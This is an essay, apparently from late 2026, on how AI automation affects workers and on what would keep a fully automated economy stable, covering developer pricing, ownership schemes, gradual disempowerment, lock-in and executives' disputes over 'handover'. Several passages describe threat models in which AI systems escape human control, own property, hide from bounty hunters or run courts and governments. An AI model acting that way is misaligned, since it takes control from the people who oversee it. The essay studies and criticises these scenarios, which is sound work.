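The profit-seeking developer raises its price over time because workers leave the occupation and stop competing with it. The aim of helping the poor makes surprisingly little difference. American cashiers, for instance, come from households that are on average only slightly below the middle of the income distribution. Protecting their wages is therefore a poorly targeted way to help the poorest people, many of whom earn no wages.

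Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a dominant developer usually does the most good by charging less, except perhaps at the very start. They also oppose extra taxes on AI in this situation, because the developer's high price already limits how much AI is used. The AI Layoff Trap favours a tax because it studies many competing firms instead, each of which ignores the sales other firms lose because of it.

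The model is more useful for the next few years than for full automation. It assumes that workers leave an automated occupation at 4% a year and find work elsewhere, so the concern for stability disappears in the long run. Under full automation, there would be no other work to find. A low price for AI also does little to help someone with no income. Lehr and Restrepo find that the case for holding back weakens as taxes and benefits redistribute more, so the advice to charge less is safest where a government already redistributes the gains.

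In the model, when AI costs a fifth as much as a worker instead of half, even developers that care about stability price it almost as if they didn't. The benefits of wider use keep growing as more AI is sold, while the harm to wages from selling a little more stays limited. A conscientious developer would therefore hold back least when its AI was best at replacing people, which is discouraging for anyone relying on developers' restraint.

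Competition makes restraint more desirable but less effective. It pushes prices close to cost, so cutting them further adds little benefit, and the main reason to depart from the market price becomes protecting workers, which would mean charging more. In the model, all the competing developers share the same aims and hold back together. If only one held back, many of its customers would buy from the others.

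### What developers' own researchers can demand

Employees can sometimes make a company do things that its customers and rivals would not make it do. Curi (2026) described in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, published in October, how a small number of leading researchers had gained unusual influence over the companies they work for. The best are so scarce that developers have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

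The researchers appear to have had some influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition about pacing the development of advanced AI. At Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

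It is hard to say how much of this the researchers caused. Curi's sources say that executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and that companies wanted to shape rules they could no longer prevent. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions are based on what it sees in its own technology. OpenAI also fired three employees that week for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi interprets as a signal that the company will tolerate only limited dissent.

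The protests were about safety, regulation and politics, not the incomes of people AI displaces. They are good evidence that researchers have leverage, but no evidence that researchers would use it to help displaced workers such as accounting clerks. Many researchers also own shares in their employer, so a large tax or a generous payment to outsiders would cost them money.

Researchers' leverage over a developer depends on how much damage they could do by leaving. Suppose 100 researchers threaten to quit, and losing them would delay the developer's next model by six months and cost it $5 billion. The developer would rather make a concession that costs $1 billion than lose them. If AI later does most of the research and their departure would cause a delay of only two weeks, the loss at the same rate would be about $400 million, and the developer would let them go rather than make that concession.

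That point had not arrived by autumn 2026, since the leading models still did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a new training method. The decline may also be uneven. As with the last hours of the engineering design, the few researchers who can do the remaining steps may be able to demand more and more until a model learns those steps too.

A developer that adopts a policy because it fears losing its staff can withdraw the policy when it no longer needs them. Its researchers face the same problem as an expert whose company offers to pay her after she has written down what she knows. Researchers who want to protect themselves or other people therefore have reason to act while they are still needed, and to ask for something they can enforce.

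## What would make the endpoint stable

Suppose the researchers at a leading AI developer used their leverage while they still had it, and set the terms on which everyone else would live after full automation. They would probably ask for a large regular payment to each person. But the payment would have to outlast the people who agreed to it, so the researchers would also need to consider what could end it.

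Four tests cover most of the ways an arrangement could fail:

1. The repair test: the machines can maintain themselves.
2. The cost-of-living test: people's incomes keep up with the price of land, energy and food.
3. The self-interest test: nobody able to end the arrangement would gain by ending it.
4. The control test: people remain in control of the AI systems that run it.

People may be better off when the machines fail the repair test. If power stations still need human technicians, the technicians can strike. They lose that leverage once production maintains itself, so an arrangement that depends on it is not a stable endpoint. A single country can also fail the test even if the world as a whole passes. If its robots run on imported chips, foreign suppliers can halt its economy.

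Incomes can fall behind living costs even while most things get cheaper. Suppose a government pays each adult $20,000 a year and raises the payment by 3% annually. Rent, energy and food cost $12,000 at first, but rise by 8% a year because data centres and robot factories are bidding for the same land and electricity. After eleven years, these essentials cost more than the whole payment. An average price index might not show the problem, because software and medical advice would have become almost free. A fixed share of national income would protect people better than an amount set in dollars, as long as the cost of essentials rose no faster than the economy grew.

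The self-interest test applies to everyone with the power to end the arrangement, which could include owners, voters, a finance minister or a foreign army. An arrangement can pass even if none of them is kind. The one with the selfish owners failed because they stopped paying once automated policing became cheap enough.

An arrangement passes the control test if people could order the AI systems to do something different and the systems would obey. The test doesn't specify how many people need that power.

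### Stable and bad

A dictator with robots that repair one another and drones that defeat every uprising could give the population nothing and stay in power. Production would maintain itself, a person would be in control, and the only person able to change the arrangement would like it. The economy would fail only the cost-of-living test, and the people harmed by that failure couldn't do anything about it. If the dictator also arranged a reliable succession, this would be about as stable as an economy can get.

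In the opposite case, people live comfortably but no longer direct their civilisation. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a vision of this kind, called "handover", in which people entrust their future to a godlike AI. She found the vision to be common among people working on AI in San Francisco. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one.

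Some people would choose this. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let such an AI set its own direction, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its goals matched what was good for them. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that. If the AI were as good as Alexander hopes, people might live comfortably forever, and some would accept the loss of control in return. But if people were wrong about the AI, they could not correct the mistake, so the control test matters even to someone who cares only about comfort.

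### Five ways of owning the machines

Ownership makes little difference to the repair test, because a robot can mend a power line no matter who owns it. The table therefore compares five arrangements on only the other three tests, on the assumption that production maintains itself.

| Arrangement | Do incomes keep up with living costs? | Who might gain by ending it? | Who controls the AI? | Likeliest point of failure |
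|---|---|---|---|---|
| A welfare state that taxes AI | Yes, if payments follow the price of essentials | The owners who pay the tax | Owners, within limits set by government | Owners escape or abolish the tax |
| Shares in AI capital for everyone | Yes, while people keep their shares | Large investors, and holders who want cash | Managers answerable to shareholders | People sell their shares |
| A public wealth fund | Yes, if the payout grows with the fund | Governments that want the money for something else | Managers answerable to government | Politicians divert the payout |
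| A few private owners | Only for the owners and anyone they support | The owners | The owners | Owners stop supporting other people |
| AI systems that own property | Only if people own something scarce or the systems provide for them | The AI systems | Nobody | People cannot take back control |

The welfare state depends on a small number of taxpayers with a lot to gain from its failure. If a thousand owners pay $200 billion a year to support ten million people, each owner pays an average of $200 million and each recipient gets $20,000. An owner could spend tens of millions a year on lobbyists, lawyers or a move abroad and still save money if that freed them from the tax, while a recipient might struggle to afford travel to a protest. But the recipients have ten million votes to the owners' thousand, so the tax is likely to last as long as elections decide who pays it.

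#### Shares that people can sell

The Time essay *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* recommends spreading ownership instead of "just hoping for UBI [universal basic income] that might never come". A shareholder doesn't need a legislature to approve her income every year, and her dividends can rise with AI companies' profits, which helps her cover living costs.

A shareholder's position is weaker if she can sell her shares. Suppose everyone receives shares worth $400,000 that pay 5%, or $20,000 a year. Each year 2% of the remaining holders fall ill, get into debt or trust the wrong adviser, and sell all their shares. After 35 years about half the original holders have nothing left, and neither do their children unless the government keeps issuing new shares.

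Something like this happened in Russia. Between 1992 and 1994 the government gave almost every citizen a voucher, with a face value of 10,000 roubles, to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and a small number of owners ended up with the most valuable companies.

A ban on selling would prevent this, but people who were short of cash would have reason to vote for its repeal, even though the arrangement was meant to protect them. The arrangement could then fail the self-interest test.

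Time also calls for ordinary people to train their own models and run them on affordable hardware. OpenAI's policy proposals, excerpted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, similarly hold that taking part in the AI economy should not require access to the most powerful models. A personal model might be useful to its owner, for example by doing her accounts or contesting her parking fines, but it would earn her very little income if her customers could hire a much better one from its developer.

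#### What happened to Alaska's dividend

OpenAI also proposes a public wealth fund, which would own investments on behalf of everybody. Alaska already has one, and pays nearly every resident an equal dividend from it each year. Voters agreed in 1976 to put part of the state's oil income into this Permanent Fund, which held roughly $80 billion in 2025. The dividend was $1,000 in 1982, its first year, and $1,000 again in 2025, when that bought less than a third as much. Some payments in between were far larger, including $3,284 in 2022.

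Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. After oil prices fell, the state had a large deficit and still had to pay for schools and police, so the governor vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, reducing it to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend has to compete for funding with everything else in the annual budget.

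Alaska has paid its dividend for more than forty years, which suggests that a dividend for everybody is hard to abolish, but it is much easier to shrink. Alaskans can also work, so a bad year for the dividend doesn't leave most of them hungry. People with no other income would fight harder to protect it, but would also suffer more if they failed.

To replace wages with $20,000 a year for each of 340 million Americans, a fund would have to pay out $6.8 trillion a year. If it paid out 5% of its assets annually, it would need $136 trillion, or 1,700 times the size of Alaska's fund. Full automation might create that much wealth, but the government would have to acquire it. Buying shares in AI companies would be cheaper before their value rises than afterwards.

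A fund of that size would also concentrate power in the government, which would own the AI companies, pay everyone's income and command the systems that police the public. A government that won one election might then be able to prevent another. Spreading the shares among several independent funds would reduce this risk but make it easier for a rich investor to buy influence over one of them.

#### Property without people

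When a few private owners have everything, other people live on what those owners choose to give, and the owners stop giving when they think it costs more than it is worth. The owners' position looks more secure, as long as the law requires every machine to have a human owner.

Property could end up without a human owner even if no law allowed it. The legal scholar Frank Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers, takes payments and pays for its own server. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the newsletter would keep running as before. He also considers AI agents that create further agents without anyone's instruction. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns the agents created this way.

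Governments find it hard to tax software without a known owner, which gives it an advantage over software that has one. Suppose a tax-filing service spends $40 on each customer and pays another $5 per customer in tax. An ownerless rival with the same costs before tax can undercut it by up to $5, so ownerless software spreads. Some owners might then cut their visible ties to their software to hide the income.

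Fagan thinks ordinary property law can deal with this. If someone can trace an agent to its source, it should belong to the owner of whatever produced it, much as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. If nobody can, it should belong to the first person who gains access to it and takes custody. A government or charity could offer a bounty for agents that cost more to capture than they are worth.

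This seems workable for newsletters, but much less convincing for AI systems that can hide from any bounty hunter or that own the servers they run on. Such systems might also bid against people for land and energy, and the income from what they bought would not go to any household. People who owned land could still sell or rent it to them, but those who owned nothing would have no claim on the proceeds and no human owner to tax or appeal to.

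### Why owners may become dispensable too

Automation could also leave owners with little to do, although this argument tends to treat them as the people who decide whether to keep everyone else. A business needs an owner only to provide money, make decisions and put a name on the legal documents. After automation breakaway, the income from existing machines can pay for new ones, and AI can make the decisions. The owner is then in much the same position as the worker who signs ten thousand AI decisions a day, except that her signature entitles her to the profits.

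An owner who spends profits on herself can put her company at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two companies each earn 20% a year on their capital. One owner takes 40% of the profits for houses and holidays, so her company grows by 12% a year. The other owner takes nothing, so his company grows by 20%. If both keep finding equally good investments, his company will be about four times the size of hers after twenty years. He will control more wealth on paper, but only because he will have spent none of it on himself.

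The same applies to decisions. If an owner insists on approving every contract, her company loses business to one that lets its AI sign immediately. If she approves whatever the AI recommends, her only control is the ability to say no, and after a few years she may not know enough about the business to tell when she should. Her shares are still valuable as long as courts and police enforce her claim to them. If AI systems also run the courts and police, her claim is secure only if those systems obey the law or the lawmakers.

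#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this to whole societies. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight, and create and pass on ideas.
2. AI can increasingly take over these roles, and each organisation that lets it do so gains an advantage.
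3. As institutions come to depend less on people, the pressures that used to correct them when they treated people badly grow weaker.
4. People might try to use one institution to repair another, for instance by passing laws that protect their economic position. But companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence both the laws and public opinion.
5. People could therefore lose influence everywhere at about the same time, perhaps permanently.

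This goes further than the intelligence curse, in which rulers and owners keep their power but no longer have a reason to share. Here even a president might lose the ability to change what her government does. The argument also doesn't require any AI system to rebel. Even if each one did what its user asked, the users could still end up with a society that none of them wanted.

Step 2 predates the paper. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies automating their management one after another, because those that did so could act faster than their rivals. In his scenario, the automated companies come to trade mainly with each other, forming a "production web", and eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland. Some people in the industry think the selection is already under way. An OpenAI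 employee who posts as "roon", quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), says that betting on the future of machines has been the best predictor of an organisation's success in recent decades.

How quickly people hand decisions to AI depends on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep a person involved. A week of human deliberation is ruinous when a rival can copy a product in an afternoon, but it hardly matters for a decision that comes up once a year, such as whether to build a dam. Competition therefore gives people little reason to hand over the largest and rarest decisions, and they might keep making those long after they had stopped making any others. But they would still need to understand enough to decide well, and much of that understanding might have come from making the smaller decisions.

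#### Law, property and loyal machines

Ownership has often outlasted the usefulness of the owner. The Grosvenor family acquired the land that became Mayfair and Belgravia, in central London, through a marriage in 1677. The family still owns much of it after an industrial revolution, two world wars and the arrival of mass democracy, even though the buildings there could be run without them.

Large owners also have a selfish reason to respect small owners' property. They need secure property rights to trade with one another, and a court that let a company seize the shares of ten million households might one day let a rival seize the company. This is a serious objection to the idea that property rights would disappear. It is strongest for claims that take the same legal form as the large owners' own wealth, so ordinary shares are harder to cancel than welfare payments.

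But property law protects only people who have property. It kept the Grosvenors rich and did nothing for Highland tenants, whose claim to their land rested on custom. Even clear legal title may not be enough, since Russia's landowners had it and still lost their property after 1917. A state can also exclude one group while honouring contracts with everyone else, as Kuwait has done with the people whose citizenship it cancelled. And in every past upheaval people still staffed the courts and the police, so there is no historical example of property rights being enforced without them.

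*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that gradual scenarios bring society into the discussion of AI risk without working out the social side in enough detail. It describes one scenario in which AI systems come to orchestrate society and people never challenge them. That does seem unlikely. People tend to notice when they lose their income, and the crofters won secure tenancies after they stopped paying rent. But the crofters faced marines and politicians who needed votes. A challenge would be much less likely to succeed once AI controlled the military and the government, so the objection is stronger for the early years than for the later ones.

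AI might also help people protect their interests. If AI systems reliably do what people intend, a retired clerk could have an adviser that reads every bill before parliament, explains which ones threaten her income and helps her organise against them. A tax office could trace hidden profits that no human inspector would find. Most of the ways institutions stop serving people depend on nobody noticing or nobody having time to act, and AI of this kind would help with both.

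Loyal AI advisers would help less with unequal power. If ten million people have one assistant each and a company has a billion agents, the company has the advantage even if all of them are loyal. Loyal advisers also don't remove each worker's incentive to make a separate deal. If 1,000 workers have the same knowledge, an honest adviser would still have to tell each of them to sell it for whatever the company offered, unless the advisers could arrange an agreement that nobody could break. They might be able to, since AI systems could negotiate for millions of people at once, but nobody has tried this on anything like the necessary scale.

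People would also have to keep the systems loyal. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed using AI to monitor and control other AI, with trustworthy systems always kept ahead of untrustworthy ones. Mowshowitz considers this an excellent account of the problem but points out that the proposal requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

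### Endless competition or permanent control

The LessWrong post *human empowerment in an ai society* distinguishes two ways people could lose power: a few people could disempower the rest in an authoritarian regime, or a bad equilibrium could leave every participant powerless, like an arms race that no country wanted. These lead to very different predictions about the long run.

One prediction is that competition never ends and gradually removes everything that isn't productive. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that art, play and perhaps consciousness could disappear if beings without them worked more efficiently. Support for people who don't work would be an obvious thing to cut.

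How much competition would threaten people depends on whether the cost of keeping them grows. If it stays fixed, the danger would be greatest in the early years. Suppose two AI economies each earn $1 trillion a year, and one spends $200 billion of it on people. That leaves it a fifth less to invest than its rival, which is a severe disadvantage. If it manages to grow a thousandfold anyway, the same $200 billion is only 0.02% of its income, and the disadvantage has practically disappeared.

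But people take up space that could hold solar panels or data centres, and the income forgone by leaving them their homes and fields rises as the economy grows. Keeping people might then take a constant or even rising share of output, and the competitive pressure to stop would never ease. The outcome also depends on what happens to an economy that falls behind. An economy with safe borders can be a tenth of its rival's size and still support everyone in comfort, but one that a larger rival can conquer or buy land from eventually loses everything by being generous.

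The other prediction is that someone wins and stays in power. Past regimes ended when rulers died, heirs disagreed, armies mutinied or ideas changed. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove most of these causes. AI systems don't age, and exact copies of their goals could be stored in many places and checked against each other to prevent accidental changes. A ruler or coalition could write down how society should work, and the systems could keep enforcing those rules long after the people who wrote them had died.

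Under endless competition, a displaced clerk's income would be under pressure even if almost everybody wanted her to have it. She would be safest with a claim on something the competitors needed, such as land, and would have to limit her spending so that she never had to sell it. Under permanent control, her income would depend on the terms that the first holders of power set. Those terms could last as long as the system did, whether the holders guaranteed everyone a fair share, forgot her, or disliked people like her.

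What is worth doing beforehand also depends on which prediction is right. Someone who expects competition to continue should want enforceable limits on it, such as an agreement between countries to reserve land and energy for people. A person who expects permanent control should care most about who helps write the first terms and whether later generations can change them. In 2026 several rival companies were building advanced AI, which looks like the start of continued competition, but one competitor could eventually win, or rivals who fear losing may prefer to share power permanently.

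### The November 2026 dispute over control

Executives at the leading developers began to argue publicly about the control test in the autumn of 2026. In October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He did not mean that people in the industry liked the idea, and he urged his listeners to reject the consensus. In November he published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

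Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, joined in on 22 November, after an Anthropic employee posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang wrote, as Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. He wanted technology that gave all humans more agency, and he criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable. He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. If he is right about that, Meta would have to avoid building such an AI as well as oppose a handover.

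Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar position at a New York Times conference that month, where he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). In September he had told the United Nations Security Council that powerful AI should stay under human control and international oversight.

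On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. His 2024 essay described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems think "makes sense to reward in humans", with the criteria perhaps derived from human values. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

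Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He said he opposes AI that governs society but often supports AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives, without naming them, of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products as everyone else.

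Observers disagreed about how well this answered the report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, while Castro reported that he had pointed to essays and interviews in which he called for democratic oversight of AI. Both accounts could be true if he cited only the texts that supported him. Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with every other public statement by Amodei that he knew of. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

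All three executives say they don't want government by AI, and all of them run companies or divisions that automate more human work with each new model. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for a car but much less clear for a ministry. Calculating a pension, detecting fraud, drafting a regulation, predicting its effects and summarising the public's objections are all tasks. If AI did all of them, a minister could keep all her legal powers but have no independent basis for using them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a similar outcome, in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

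Amodei named two situations in which companies might need to slow or stop: when automation threatens severe job disruption, and when AI helps to build its successors without enough human supervision. These are more specific than a promise of human agency, but he did not say who would decide whether the disruption was severe. Mowshowitz thinks every suggested alternative to handover is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. None of the three companies has adopted that plan.
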